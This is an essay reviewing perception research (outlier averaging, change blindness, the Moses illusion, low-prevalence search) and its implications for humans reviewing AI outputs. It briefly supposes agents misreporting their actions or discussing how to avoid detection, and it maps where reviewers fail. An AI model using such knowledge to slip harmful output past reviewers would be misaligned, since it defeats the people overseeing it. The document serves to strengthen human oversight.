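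An odd item can be far from a set's average but close to the edge of its range. Suppose the average tilt is zero and the odd bar is tilted 50 degrees. If the other bars range from −20 to 20 degrees, the odd bar is 30 degrees beyond the edge. If they range from −40 to 40 degrees, it is only 10 degrees beyond the edge and should be much harder to find, although it is just as far from the average. A reviewer would face the harder case when looking for one seriously harmful output among others that range from harmless to questionable.

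Duncan and Humphreys (1989), in *Visual search and stimulus similarity*, proposed that search becomes harder as the target looks more like the other items and as those items look less like one another. Each factor matters more when the other also makes search hard. Variety among the other items does little harm if the target is very different from all of them, and people can cope fairly well with a target that resembles the other items if those items are identical.

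Duncan and Humphreys explained this as a competition between items for a place in short-term visual memory. Items that match what the person is looking for compete more strongly, so a harmless item that resembles the target competes strongly with it. Similar harmless items also form groups that people can reject together, so varied ones are harder to dismiss.

This account differs somewhat from Hochstein and colleagues' finding that the width of a cloud's range had little effect by itself on outlier detection. In many displays the two lead to the same prediction, because making the other items more varied also brings the edge of their range closer to the target. Their predictions differ when the items become more varied but the target stays equally far from the edge, because Duncan and Humphreys would still expect search to be harder. Bars that differ only in tilt may be too simple to show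 the difficulty that varied letters or pictures cause.

Harmful AI outputs often differ from harmless ones in meaning more than in appearance. Research on faces suggests that people find some items quickly because of how they look rather than what they mean. *Emotions and personality traits as high-level factors in visual attention*, a review, describes experiments by Calvo and Nummenmaa in which people found happy faces among neutral ones faster than angry or fearful faces. Turning the faces upside down, which disrupts perception of the whole face but leaves its parts intact, did not significantly affect the search for happy faces. Calvo and Nummenmaa attributed the faster search for happy faces to single visible features. The review calls the wider evidence mixed, but these experiments give no reason to expect people to find a threat quickly just because it is important.

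A bloody picture in a grid of pale ones would probably pop out. If a chat reply recommends a dangerous dose in the same font and polite tone as 19 safe replies, no visible feature distinguishes it, so the reviewer would have to read it.

### Whether a discounted item is a missed item

Of the experiments on discounting, Haberman and Whitney's offers the best support for the idea that reviewers who form an impression of a whole batch will overlook the harmful output in it. People in that study both discounted the deviant faces and failed to locate them. But they might have missed those faces because faces are hard to find, whether or not they were averaging. Expressions are complex, and Epstein and colleagues note that faces often fail to pop out even when people are searching for them.

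The tilted lines are different because a line tilted 72 degrees away from ten similar lines is far outside their range and, by Hochstein and colleagues' findings, should be easy to detect. Yet people discounted such lines when they judged the average. Epstein and colleagues never told participants to expect outliers or asked whether they had seen any. They treat whether people register an outlier as a separate question from how much it affects the average.

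In *Contributions of ensemble perception to outlier representation precision*, Avci and Boduroglu provide more direct evidence against equating the two. People registered an outlier's orientation more accurately when the outlier was more distinct. Comparisons with simulations ruled out that people were attending to the outlier at the expense of the set. Avci and Boduroglu conclude that people represented a distinct outlier separately, alongside a summary of the remaining items. An item could therefore have little influence on the average because people had noticed that it didn't belong.

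The extra weight an item gets in a viewer's impression of a set doesn't prove that the viewer detected it, either. Goldenberg and colleagues' participants overestimated the emotion of crowds after looking directly at only a quarter of the faces. A reviewer might similarly sense that something was wrong in a grid without knowing which picture was responsible. That could still be useful if it prompted a second look.

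Averaging may also make an odd item easier to miss by changing where people look. In *Robust sampling of decision information during perceptual choice*, Vandormael, Herce Castañón and colleagues asked people whether the average of an array of numbers was above or below a reference value. People looked more at numbers that were less informative about the correct answer, the opposite of what a search for extremes would require. If reviewers behave the same way, asking them to rate a whole batch could make them look less at the outputs that matter most. Asking them to find the worst output should not have this effect.

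A reviewer might also see the odd item but underrate it. *Contextual perception of emotional faces in dynamic crowds* reports that an angry face looked less intense among happy faces. Corbett and Anthony (2026), in *The Whole Warps the Parts*, found that the direction of such errors depends on attention. People saw grids of nine circles. Every grid included the same medium-sized circle, and the other circles were mostly smaller or mostly larger. When a cue marked the medium circle's location, people's judgments of its size shifted away from the set's average or barely changed. Without a cue, people judged only whether a test circle had appeared anywhere in the grid, and the size they were most likely to accept shifted toward the average.

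Some of that shift toward the average may reflect correct answers, since a display of mostly small circles contains more small sizes. The medium circle was also not an outlier. The study therefore doesn't show that a reviewer would judge an extreme output to be milder than it is. It does suggest that marking an output for individual attention can change both how people judge it and how precisely they judge it.

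### Which conditions favor each result

| | The odd item | The other items | The viewer's task and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discounting** | Separated from the rest by a wide gap | Tightly grouped | Judges the average of everything, often from a glance of half a second or less |
| **Extra weight** | Salient, or the item the viewer is looking for | Spread over a continuous range | Judges the average of displays lasting from half a second to three seconds |
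| **Pop-out** | Differs in a simple visible feature and lies well beyond the range of the rest | Similar to one another | Looks for an odd item |

Discounting and pop-out need much the same kind of display. An item far outside a tight group is easy both to exclude from an average and to find in a search, so the result an experimenter records may depend on the viewer's task.

It is harder to explain why people discount extreme items in some experiments and give them extra weight in others, because both occur when people judge averages. One explanation is that the experiments used different kinds of extreme items. A large disc is more salient than a small one, and a furious face more than a neutral one, but a line tilted to the left is no more salient than one tilted to the right. The extreme items in the experiments on extra weight were also part of a continuous spread, with no wide gap between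 them and the other items.

Viewing time is another possible explanation. In the experiments with tilted lines, discounting increased over the first half second, while Goldenberg and colleagues' participants had at least a second, long enough to move their eyes and linger on particular faces. But items can get extra weight without a longer look. Iakovlev and Utochkin showed large and small triangles for only half a second, and the large ones still had more influence. These explanations come from comparing experiments that differed in several ways at once. Goldenberg and colleagues consider it unclear whether a strongly emotional outlier would increase or reduce the overestimate. It is likewise unclear how a picture that is both shocking and unlike everything around it would affect a reviewer's impression of the whole grid.

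## Experiments on unnoticed changes

Reviewers can sometimes recognize a problem only by comparing an output with an earlier version, as when an agent edits a file or a new model answers an old prompt. Experiments on change blindness test how well people make such comparisons. Most use photographs or simple shapes.

### The flicker method

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, took 48 color photographs of real scenes and made an altered copy of each. In the copy, one object or area had changed color, moved, appeared or disappeared. Viewers saw the original photograph for 240 milliseconds, then a gray blank for 80, then both again. The altered copy followed in the same pattern, and the whole sequence repeated until the viewer pressed a key or a minute had passed. Viewers then had to describe the change, so a lucky key press didn't count. The picture switched versions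 every 640 milliseconds, and the researchers counted these switches, or alternations.

To find out which parts of a scene interest people, the experimenters asked five other people to describe each photograph briefly. An object was of central interest if at least three of them mentioned it, and of marginal interest if none did.

The ten viewers needed an average of 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find a central change and 17.1 (10.9 seconds) to find a marginal one, even though the marginal changes were over 20% larger in area. Viewers took 16.2 alternations to notice that a railing behind some people had moved, but 4.0 to notice a helicopter in another photograph that had moved about as far. For some pictures, viewers needed more than 80 alternations. When Rensink and colleagues removed the blanks, the average fell to 1.4 alternations, and viewers no longer found central changes significantly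 faster than marginal ones.

Rensink and colleagues tested whether 240 milliseconds was too short for viewers to store a picture, which earlier research suggested takes about 400. They removed only the blank between the two showings of the same version, so that each version stayed up for 560 milliseconds. Viewers did not find the changes significantly faster. In another experiment, viewers were given a word or two before each trial naming the part that would change. They then found both kinds of change much sooner, so the flicker had not made the objects hard to see. These results suggest that a hint about where to look helps a reviewer comparing two versions of a picture more than a slightly longer look at each version.

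### How a blank hides a change

A sudden change normally produces a small burst of motion at one place on the screen, which draws the viewer's attention there. A blank changes the brightness of the whole picture at once. *Change Blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) explains that this hides the local signal, so the viewer can't see the object change as it happens. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see a change only if they are attending to the object that changes, and that without the signal they have to search for the change.

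If that is right, other events that hide the signal should also cause change blindness. Rensink (2002), in *Change Detection*, lists many that do, including blinks, film cuts, sudden shifts of the whole display and objects that briefly block the view. Eye movements also cause it, because they blur the image on the retina. Simons and Rensink (2005), in another article titled *Change blindness*, describe an experiment in which half the observers didn't notice two cowboys on a bench exchanging heads during an eye movement.

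Experiments with "mudsplashes" show that change blindness can occur without a blank, which might itself cause it by erasing the viewer's impression of the first picture. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) describes the method, in which the photograph stays on the screen and several shapes flash on it at the moment of the change, like mud hitting a windshield. The shapes don't cover the change, and someone who knows where to look can watch it happen. Other viewers still have trouble finding it, although they need fewer alternations than with a blank.

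Simons and colleagues then removed the distraction as well. They let one version of a photograph dissolve into a second version over 12 seconds and asked people to click on what had changed. Other participants saw the first version for about 11 seconds, a blank for a quarter of a second and then the second version. The table gives the share of changes people found, along with results from a control group that saw the same changes happen instantly.

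| Change | Gradual | Across a blank | Instant, no blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object appears or disappears | 64% | 57% | 97% |
| Object changes color | 31% | 41% | 92% |

The gap between 64% and 57% was not statistically significant, but people did find gradual color changes less often than color changes across a blank. Guessing may have raised all these figures slightly, since people who saw only one version and guessed what would change were right 16% of the time for objects and 20% for colors. Changes that covered a larger area were no easier to find.

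Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching for a gradual change expect it to catch their eye, so they make less effort to memorize the picture. One participant in a pilot study stopped relying on the change to catch their eye and instead studied the picture at the start, closed their eyes and looked again at the end.

More recent work with video found even poorer detection. *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli* reports an experiment in which 58 people noticed only 4 of 174 slow color changes. If the style of generated images drifted gradually over hundreds of images, a reviewer would also have no sudden change to notice, but one who kept some early images could compare them with the latest ones.

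### A few items at a time

Without a signal, the viewer has to remember some items from the first view and compare them with the second. Rensink estimates that people can watch at most four or five items at once for changes in orientation.

Estimates of this kind come partly from the one-shot method, in which the display changes at most once and the viewer says whether anything is different. Simons (2000) points out in *Current Approaches to Change Blindness* that some one-shot trials contain no change, so researchers can measure sensitivity and criterion separately. In early experiments with letters and simple figures, which Rensink and colleagues summarize, people did about as well as they would have by monitoring four or five randomly chosen items.

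A simple model shows what such a limit implies. Suppose a display contains 40 items, one of which changes, and the viewer compares four items per alternation and always recognizes a change in an item they compare. A viewer who never checks the same item twice works through ten groups of four. The changed item is equally likely to be in any group, so the search takes (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10, or 5.5 alternations on average. A viewer who keeps no track and picks four items at random each time has a 4/40, or 10%, chance of success on each alternation, and needs 1/0.1 = 10 on average. For N items compared k at a time, with N a multiple of k:

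average with no repeats = (N/k + 1)/2

average with no record = N/k

The methodical viewer always finds the change within ten alternations. The other viewer still hasn't found it 35% of the time after ten, and 12% of the time after 20.

Real viewers don't treat all items alike. In the version of the model where the viewer doesn't keep track of which items they have checked, the average of 7.3 alternations for changes of central interest corresponds to a 14% chance of finding the change on each alternation, and the average of 17.1 for changes of marginal interest corresponds to a 6% chance. This difference would arise if viewers checked the interesting objects a little more than twice as often as the rest.

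Under the model, the chance of catching a change that happens only once is also k/N, which is 10% for a display of 40 items and 25% for one of 16. A reviewer who glances at a grid of 40 pictures, loads the updated grid and glances again would have about a 10% chance of noticing a changed picture if every picture were equally likely to have changed and nothing drew attention to the one that did.

Reviewers can often find differences more easily by viewing both versions side by side. Rensink treats finding a difference between side-by-side pictures as a separate task from detecting a change over time, because the viewer can look back and forth and has less to remember. The viewer still has to compare the pictures part by part, since they produce no motion signal. Switching between two aligned pictures with no blank would restore that signal, as in the trials where viewers needed only 1.4 alternations.

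### Changes to the center of attention

In 1998, Simons and Levin found that people often fail to recognize a change in an item they are attending to, contrary to the model's assumption that they always recognize it. An experimenter carrying a map stopped pedestrians on a university campus and asked for directions. After 10 or 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between them. The experimenter took over one end of the door and left with it, while the person who had been carrying that end stayed behind and continued the conversation. The two men differed in height, clothing and voice, but only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the switch.

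The seven who noticed the switch were all students of about the experimenters' age, while those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that the students had paid attention to what distinguished each man because they saw the men as members of their own group. When they repeated the experiment with the same two men dressed as construction workers, only 4 of 12 students reported the switch. One who missed it explained that she had seen him only as a construction worker. The samples were very small, but the explanation is plausible, and it could apply to a reviewer who has classified a picture as a routine product shot and no longer looks at its details.

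The pedestrians had no reason to expect a change. According to Rensink, people generally miss far more changes when nobody has warned them. A reviewer whose job is to compare versions is therefore better placed than the pedestrians to notice a change, but may be little better placed when the change is in something they weren't asked to check.

### A changed average without a located change

If people can judge the average of a set while knowing little about its members, they might sense that the average has changed without knowing which items changed. Haberman and Whitney tested this with ten people in *Efficient summary statistical representation when change localization fails* (2011). This is the experiment on changing faces that Whitney and Yamanashi Leib describe in their review. In each trial, participants saw a set of 16 faces for one second, then a second set after a half-second gap.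 Twelve faces stayed the same. The other four, either the happiest or the saddest in the first set, moved to the opposite extreme. Participants said which set was happier on average, then tried to point to any one of the places where a face had changed.

Participants located a change in 51.5% of trials. Guessing would have produced 25%, so they did better than chance, contrary to the review's description. The chance of including a changed face would have been 45% for someone who attended to two faces and 61% for someone who attended to three, so the score is what we would expect if participants kept track of two or three faces.

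Participants chose the happier set 72.4% of the time. However, anyone who sees one face turn from sad to happy can work out the answer without averaging. Haberman and Whitney therefore looked separately at the trials in which participants pointed to the wrong place. In those trials, participants still chose the happier set 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about a quarter of these trials.

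*Can change detection succeed when change localization fails?* (2020) disputes this conclusion. In four experiments, it found little evidence that people could reliably detect a change in the average size or emotion of a set when they couldn't locate a changed item. The paper argues that people attend to a few faces and infer the direction of the overall change from those. Someone might notice one face becoming happier but misremember where it was, and so choose the right set and point to the wrong place without having averaged the faces.

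An experiment with colored disks provides stronger evidence that people can sense a change without locating it. Howe and Webb (2014), in *Detecting Unidentified Changes*, showed ten people 30 disks, each randomly red or green, for a second and a half. After a one-second blank, the disks reappeared. In 100 of the 140 trials, three disks of one color had switched to the other, which altered the proportion of red to green. Participants said whether anything had changed and, if so, clicked on the disk they thought most likely to have changed. On average they noticed 88.7 of the 100 changes but clicked on a changed disk in only 64.2 of those trials, so in the other 24.5 they noticed a change but couldn't locate it.

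Some of those reports must have been guesses, and Howe and Webb used the trials without a change to estimate how many. Suppose a viewer reports a change in 10% of unchanged displays and misses 18 of 100 real changes. If the viewer also guesses yes for 10% of the changes they don't detect, the 18 misses are the other 90%, so the viewer failed to detect 20 changes and guessed yes for two of them. A random click misses all three changed disks 90% of the time, so guessing would account for about 1.8 such reports. For the actual participants, the estimate was 3.2, far below the observed 24.5.

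In another experiment, the display contained 15 rectangles, each half red and half green. In two of them, the red and green halves switched places, which left the overall proportion of colors the same. Participants now correctly reported a change without locating it in 11.2 trials, not significantly more than the 7.6 expected from guessing. This supports the idea that they had been monitoring the proportion of colors, although the two experiments' displays also differed in the number and type of items.

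It is less certain that people can sense changes in natural scenes without locating them. Howe and Webb describe a 2004 study in which Rensink asked viewers of flickering photographs to press a key when they first detected a change and again when they could see what it was. About 30% of viewers reliably left more than a second between the two presses, and Rensink concluded that they could sense a change before seeing it. Simons and colleagues later repeated the study with new viewers and found that raising the cutoff from one second to 1.5 excluded more than 80% of the viewers who had seemed to sense changes. Those viewers may have suspected a particular change and waited for it to happen again before pressing the second key. Howe and Webb avoided that problem by showing each photograph only once. Participants compared two photographs of a woman who might, for example, have put on a hat or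 removed her earrings. They detected a change but misidentified it in 13.0 of 100 trials, compared with the 8.7 expected from guessing. This effect was much smaller than the one with the disks.

If a new image model made most of its pictures slightly darker or redder, a reviewer comparing two grids might therefore sense the shift without being able to point to an example. If the new model corrected one harmful picture and introduced another, the average might hardly change, and the reviewer would have to compare individual pictures to find the new harmful one.

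### Missed changes and memory

Simons and Rensink reject the inference, drawn by some researchers, that change blindness shows people store very little of what they see. Suppose someone looks at a chart, looks away, and doesn't notice on looking back that a blue bar has turned green. They may have stored the color blue but lost it before they looked back. The information may also have survived in a part of the visual system that isn't available for conscious comparison, or in a form that they can't compare with the new chart. Or they may have had a usable memory of the blue bar and never compared it with the green one. Simons and Rensink found no study that had ruled out all these possibilities.

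Simons and Ambinder describe work by Mitroff, Simons and Levin in which people who had missed a change could still recognize both the old and new objects at better than chance levels. These people had kept some information about each object but had not used it to detect the change. This finding corrects a 1997 proposal by Rensink and colleagues that new images simply overwrite whatever people have not attended to.

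Other misses probably do reflect poor storage. *Are failures to look, to represent, or to learn associated with change blindness during screen-capture video learning?* cites experiments by Levin, Simons and others in which a stranger again replaced the person a participant was talking to. Whether participants noticed was strongly related to how well they could recognize the people involved afterward. Rensink also argued in 2002 that slow comparison can't be the main limit, because people can compare items already in short-term memory at about 20 milliseconds each, but searching for a change takes about 100 milliseconds per item. That argument concerns people who are deliberately comparing items, so it doesn't explain why someone might never make the comparison.

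Software can often keep the old version available so that reviewers don't have to remember it. That doesn't help a reviewer who never opens the old version, or who has both versions on screen and doesn't compare the part that changed.

### Overconfidence about noticing changes

People greatly overestimate how many changes they would notice. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) reports that participants in a study by Levin and colleagues (2000) predicted 83% accuracy for changes that only 11% of people had detected in earlier experiments. People overestimated even when they imagined a gap of more than an hour between the two views. In a related study, fewer than 15% of people mentioned memory when they explained their predictions, and some wrote that the changes would "just pop out."

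The people who made these predictions had not taken the original tests, and they knew that a change would occur. Beck and colleagues examined how much such knowledge matters by showing 125 students pictures of rooms and tables containing 4 to 11 objects, one of which turned into a different object during a brief blank. Some students knew they were looking for changes. Others were searching for a pair of eyeglasses and learned about the change only when the researchers asked whether they had seen one. The second group missed more changes, especially in pictures with many objects.

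Another 50 students predicted how well people would do in one of the two situations. They were too optimistic about both, and didn't expect a warning to matter more in crowded pictures. Before each picture they read exactly which object would change and what it would become, which may have made the change seem more obvious than it would be to someone searching for it. In a second experiment, emphasizing the difference between the two situations reduced the error in predictions but didn't eliminate it.

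People also use their own success or failure to judge what others would notice. *Differential Effects of Experience and Information Cues on Metacognitive Judgments* reports an experiment with 80 people in which 72.5% noticed a conspicuous change and 22.5% a subtle one. Those who noticed their change rated how likely others were to notice it at 5.71 on average, compared with 2.95 among those who missed it. These ratings did not differ significantly with how conspicuous the change was. A reviewer who spots a subtle change may therefore assume that colleagues would notice it too, and not warn them.

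## Experiments with words, numbers and sequences

Most AI outputs are text, which people have to read a few words at a time, so vision experiments can't show by themselves how reviewers will handle chat replies or transcripts. In close counterparts to change-blindness experiments, psychologists have tested whether readers notice a word that has changed or doesn't belong. The nearest counterparts to ensemble-perception experiments use numbers and pictures.

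### Changed words in a repeated passage

Sturt, Sanford, Stewart and Dawydiak used a text version of the change-blindness experiments in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004). People read a short passage twice, sometimes with one word changed the second time, and tried to identify any change. The new word was either close in meaning to the old one ("cider" could become "beer") or unrelated ("cider" could become "music").

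The researchers also varied whether the sentence put the word in focus, that is, presented it as the important information. "It was the cider that he spilled" puts "cider" in focus, while "He spilled the cider when the phone rang" does not. Readers noticed close changes more often when the word was in focus. Focus made no difference to unrelated changes, which readers noticed nearly every time. Sturt and colleagues concluded that readers don't always store the full meaning of a word. A reader who stored "cider" only as some kind of drink would not notice a change to "beer".

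In *Shallow processing and attention capture in written and spoken discourse*, Sanford, Sanford and colleagues (2006) found that people also detected more changes when words were emphasized, through italics in text or stress in speech. In earlier experiments, in *Depth of lexical-semantic processing and sentential load*, Sanford, Sanford and colleagues found that people detected fewer changes when the sentences were harder to process.

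In *Perspective effects during reading*, Bohan and Filik tested whether taking a character's perspective affects how well readers notice a changed word. They gave 32 students four-sentence stories about two characters and told them which character's perspective to take. The students knew that a word might change and read at their own pace. They had to name the changed word, so lucky guesses can't have raised the scores much. The font also changed between readings, so they couldn't rely on the look of the page. In one story, John was good at making "cakes", which became either "buns" or "sweets".

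| Change in meaning | Word relevant to the reader's character | Word relevant to the other character |
|---|---|---|
| Close ("cakes" to "buns") | 49% detected | 34% detected |
| More distant ("cakes" to "sweets") | 80% detected | 60% detected |

Taking a character's perspective helped readers notice both kinds of change, whereas focus had helped only with close ones. Bohan and Filik point out that this contrast may be an artifact. Readers in the earlier experiments caught almost all the unrelated changes, so focus had no room to improve their scores. Those changes, such as "cider" to "music", were much larger than the change from "cakes" to "sweets" in the perspective experiment.

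In a second experiment, 30 students read one long story about a house viewing from the perspective of either a burglar or a house-buyer. They also took a test of how much they could hold in mind while reading. Among the 11 with the lowest scores, those reading as burglars caught 88% of the changes that would interest a burglar and 52% of those that would interest a buyer. Those reading as buyers caught 58% and 87%, respectively. The 13 students with the highest scores caught 72–81% of both kinds in either role. These groups are very small, but the results raise the possibility that telling reviewers to look for one kind of harm makes some of them worse at noticing others.

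Software that highlights differences is less useful when two texts describe the same work in different words. Suppose an agent writes in its plan that it will copy customer records, then writes in its final report that it moved them. The two words are close in meaning, and a reviewer who remembers only that the agent did something with the records could easily miss the discrepancy.

### False details that fit

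Readers also miss errors that they could detect from their own knowledge. When asked how many of each animal Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the biblical story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson reported this effect, the Moses illusion, in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, recount that people in Erickson and Mattson's first experiment accepted the false detail 52.3% of the time, even though the experimenters had warned them that some questions might be faulty. In the second experiment, people judged whether statements such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark" were true, and accepted 26.5% of the false ones.

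People are more likely to miss a false word when it is closely related to the correct one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002) lists the results of two decades of such experiments. In one, by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people missed 29% of substitutions closely related to the correct word and 16% of less related ones.

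Barton and Sanford (1993) found that an error can escape notice because it fits the situation, even when detecting it requires no special knowledge. They asked people where to bury the survivors of an accident. Depending on the wording, 26–46% noticed that survivors would not be buried when the accident was a plane crash, compared with 73–93% when it was a bicycle crash. Burial is a natural topic after a plane crash, so people apparently gave less thought to the word "survivors". When the question was about burying "the surviving dead", only 23% objected.

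A common explanation is partial matching, which Reder and Cleeremans proposed in 1990. Readers compare a sentence with what they know only until the fit seems good enough. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament leaders, and the rest of the question matches the story, so readers answer it.

Several simpler explanations don't account for the illusion:

- **Ignorance.** Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, note that in one of Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, excluding questions that people turned out not to know reduced the rate of errors only from 54% to 52%. Reder and Kusbit (1991) had people study the correct facts just before the test, which reduced errors only from 35% to 31%.
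- **Skipping the word.** Reder and Kusbit also showed questions one word at a time and recorded how long people spent on each. When people missed the error, they had spent longer on the false word than on other content words.
- **Lack of effort.** Speckmann and Unkelbach offered money for correct answers in two of their four experiments, which had 914 participants in total. The payments reduced the illusion only slightly.

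Instructions had a larger effect in work by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997). People missed 18.3% of the errors when the instructions stressed accuracy, and 32.9% when they gave speed and accuracy equal importance. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) found that people were correct 62% of the time when they only had to look for errors, and 40% of the time when they also had to answer the questions. A reviewer who has to judge whether a reply is helpful while also checking it for harm may likewise do worse than one who only checks for harm, though the experiment did not involve reviewing AI outputs.

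Drawing attention to the false word also helps. When Brédart and Modolo (1988) put it in focus, as in "It was Moses who took the animals", people missed 9.2% of the errors, compared with 34.1% when another word was in focus. Kamas and colleagues printed the critical word in capitals and also found fewer misses, but partly because people had adopted a lower criterion and were more willing to call any question faulty. Highlighting words in a transcript could likewise produce more reports of harm without making reviewers much better at recognizing it.

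Speckmann and Unkelbach's first experiment provides enough data to estimate both sensitivity and criterion. They gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a false detail. Every question included the option "can't say", which was the correct answer to the faulty ones. Students chose it for 39% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones. Treating these as hits and false alarms gives a d′ of about 1.0 and a criterion of about 0.76. The invented reviewer in the earlier example had the same criterion but a d′ of 2.6. These values are rough, because some students may have chosen "can't say" when they didn't know an answer, but they suggest that people are poor at telling false details from true ones as well as reluctant to object.

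People who miss the error may still sense that something is wrong. Beucler and colleagues made participants answer quickly while holding other information in memory, then let them reconsider for as long as they wanted. Those who fell for the illusion were less confident than when they answered sound questions, even in their hurried first answers. Some participants avoided the illusion on the first try, so detecting the error doesn't always require deliberate checking. A reviewer who feels vaguely uneasy about a reply might therefore have good reason to reread it.

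How easy a text is to read may affect that sense of unease. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz found that people noticed more false details in questions when the print was hard to read, but gave fewer correct answers to questions without false details. Song and Schwarz attribute both effects to people relying less on the first answer that came to mind. Chatbots usually write fluent, neatly formatted prose, which could make their errors easier to accept, but using a less legible font to counter this would have serious drawbacks.

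Expert reviewers should overlook fewer errors within their own field. *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (Cantor and Marsh, 2017) examined whether people still overlook errors that contradict their specialist knowledge, and Speckmann and Unkelbach cite it as evidence that expertise reduces the illusion. Overlooked errors may also do harm later. Beucler and colleagues cite *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) as showing that people who have seen a distorted question are less accurate when they later answer a plain question about the same fact. A reviewer who reads hundreds of outputs containing the same plausible mistake could become less able to recognize it.

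### Averages of numbers and scenes

People can average some things that they have to interpret, such as written numbers. Brezis, Bronfman and Usher (2015) showed participants 4, 8 or 16 two-digit numbers at a rate of two per second and asked for the average. They concluded that people tend to calculate when there are four numbers and rely on an intuitive impression when there are 16. Spitzer, Waschke and Summerfield (2017) asked people to compare the averages of rapidly presented numbers and found that they gave the largest numbers extra weight. People also give extra weight to the largest discs in a display, but they discount stray lines. A reviewer watching a stream of risk scores might therefore overestimate the average when a few scores are high.

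In *Emotional judgments of scenes are influenced by unintentional averaging*, Alwis and Haberman studied pictures whose emotional tone depends on what they depict. Fifty students rated 190 scenes one at a time, from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). They then saw the same scenes in groups of four. After one second, a green border marked one scene. Half a second later, the group disappeared and the students rated the marked scene again. The other three scenes were irrelevant to the task.

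The second rating tended to move toward the average of the other three scenes. A scene first rated +5 can only stay the same or fall, so Alwis and Haberman repeated the analysis using only scenes first rated exactly +3 or −3. These ratings moved toward the average of the other scenes 73% of the time, compared with 45% for simulated viewers who answered at random. When the researchers replaced the average with one randomly chosen neighbor, ratings moved toward that neighbor 56.6% of the time. This is evidence that the shift didn't come from a single neighbor, but people who took in only two of the three might have produced similar results.

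In further experiments, the ratings moved toward the average 78% of the time when the other scenes were upside down and 62% when they were cut into squares and shuffled. Shuffling removed much of the meaning but kept the colors and other simple features, so the weaker effect suggests that meaning contributed. Shuffling didn't remove all the meaning, because people's ratings of the shuffled scenes still correlated with ratings of the originals.

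The other scenes often influenced a rating, but only slightly. When a rating moved toward their average, it moved by about 0.1 points, or 16% of the distance. That figure leaves out the trials in which the rating moved the other way, so the overall effect was smaller. If a reviewer would give a picture a harm rating of 9 by itself, and its neighbors all deserve a 1, a 16% shift would reduce the rating to 7.7. The reviewer would probably still report that picture, but one just above the threshold for reporting would be more likely to go unreported. This is only an illustration, because the scenes in each group were either all positive or all negative, and the experiment didn't test such an extreme outlier.

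The direction of the shift also conflicts with Corbett and Anthony's results for circles, where judgments of a marked circle moved away from the average or barely changed. The timing of the mark might explain the difference, because Alwis and Haberman's students looked at all four scenes for a second before they knew which one to judge.

### From short passages to long transcripts

None of these experiments asked people to judge the average of a set of sentences or documents. The results for numbers and scenes don't show how well people would do this, because people can take in a number or the mood of a picture in a fraction of a second. Someone who reads 240 words a minute reads two words in half a second and needs about 42 minutes for a 10,000-word transcript. Twenty such transcripts would take almost 14 hours. Any overall impression of them would depend on what the reader remembered and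 how they had interpreted it, and might have little to do with the process people use to average circles at a glance.

Reviewers probably form general impressions of long batches, for example that an agent is usually careful. But these experiments don't show how accurate such impressions are, or whether people give an unusual transcript too little or too much weight. The claim that a reviewer will "average away" one harmful transcript among 20 is therefore based on an analogy with vision research.

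The evidence that reviewers will miss a false or altered detail is more direct, because it comes from people reading text, often while looking for errors. The main uncertainty is how often they will miss one. The passages in these experiments were a few sentences long, and the errors were usually single words. Harmful behavior in a transcript can be much more conspicuous, such as an agent openly discussing how to avoid detection. It can also be less conspicuous, such as one wrong character in a command, and results from ordinary prose are a poor guide to how well people notice such errors.

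Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in a typical review queue. Half the passages in Bohan and Filik's first experiment and 60% of the paragraphs in their second contained a change, and half of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions were faulty. So participants had frequent reminders that there was something to find.

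## Rare targets in the laboratory, at airports and in radiology

A baggage screener, radiologist or reviewer of AI outputs may check hundreds of items without encountering a target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have measured it mainly in visual search, where a person looks for a target among other objects.

### Miss rates at different prevalences

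Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that loosely imitated X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did. At the lowest prevalence, they tended to give up in less time than they usually needed to find a tool. The 30% figure is the least certain, because even 2,000 pictures contain only 20 tools at that prevalence.

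Other laboratories have found similar or higher miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites several experiments in which untrained people missed 40% or more of the targets at a prevalence of 10% or below.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, note that slips of the finger have not proved to be a good general explanation of the effect. Some of the misses might still be slips, since a person who has pressed "no target" a hundred times in a row may press it again before they can stop themselves.

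### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

A searcher can miss more targets without becoming worse at telling targets from harmless objects. Suppose a baggage screener has a sensitivity, d′, of 2.5 at every prevalence. The table shows what happens if the screener's hit rate falls from 93% at 50% prevalence to 70% at 1% prevalence, the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. The false-alarm rates are hypothetical, calculated by holding d′ at 2.5.

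| | Lenient criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 93% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 2.4% |
| d′ | 1.48 − (−1.02) = 2.5 | 0.52 − (−1.98) = 2.5 |
| Criterion c | −0.23 | 0.73 |
| Errors in 1,000 bags, 500 with a target | 35 misses, 76 false alarms | 150 misses, 12 false alarms |
| Errors in 1,000 bags, 10 with a target | 1 miss, 151 false alarms | 3 misses, 24 false alarms |

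The lenient criterion produces fewer errors when half the bags contain a target. When only ten do, the strict criterion cuts total errors from 152 to 27 but misses about two more targets. A screener who tries to be right as often as possible will therefore adopt a stricter criterion as targets grow rare, which is a poor policy if one of the missed targets is a bomb.

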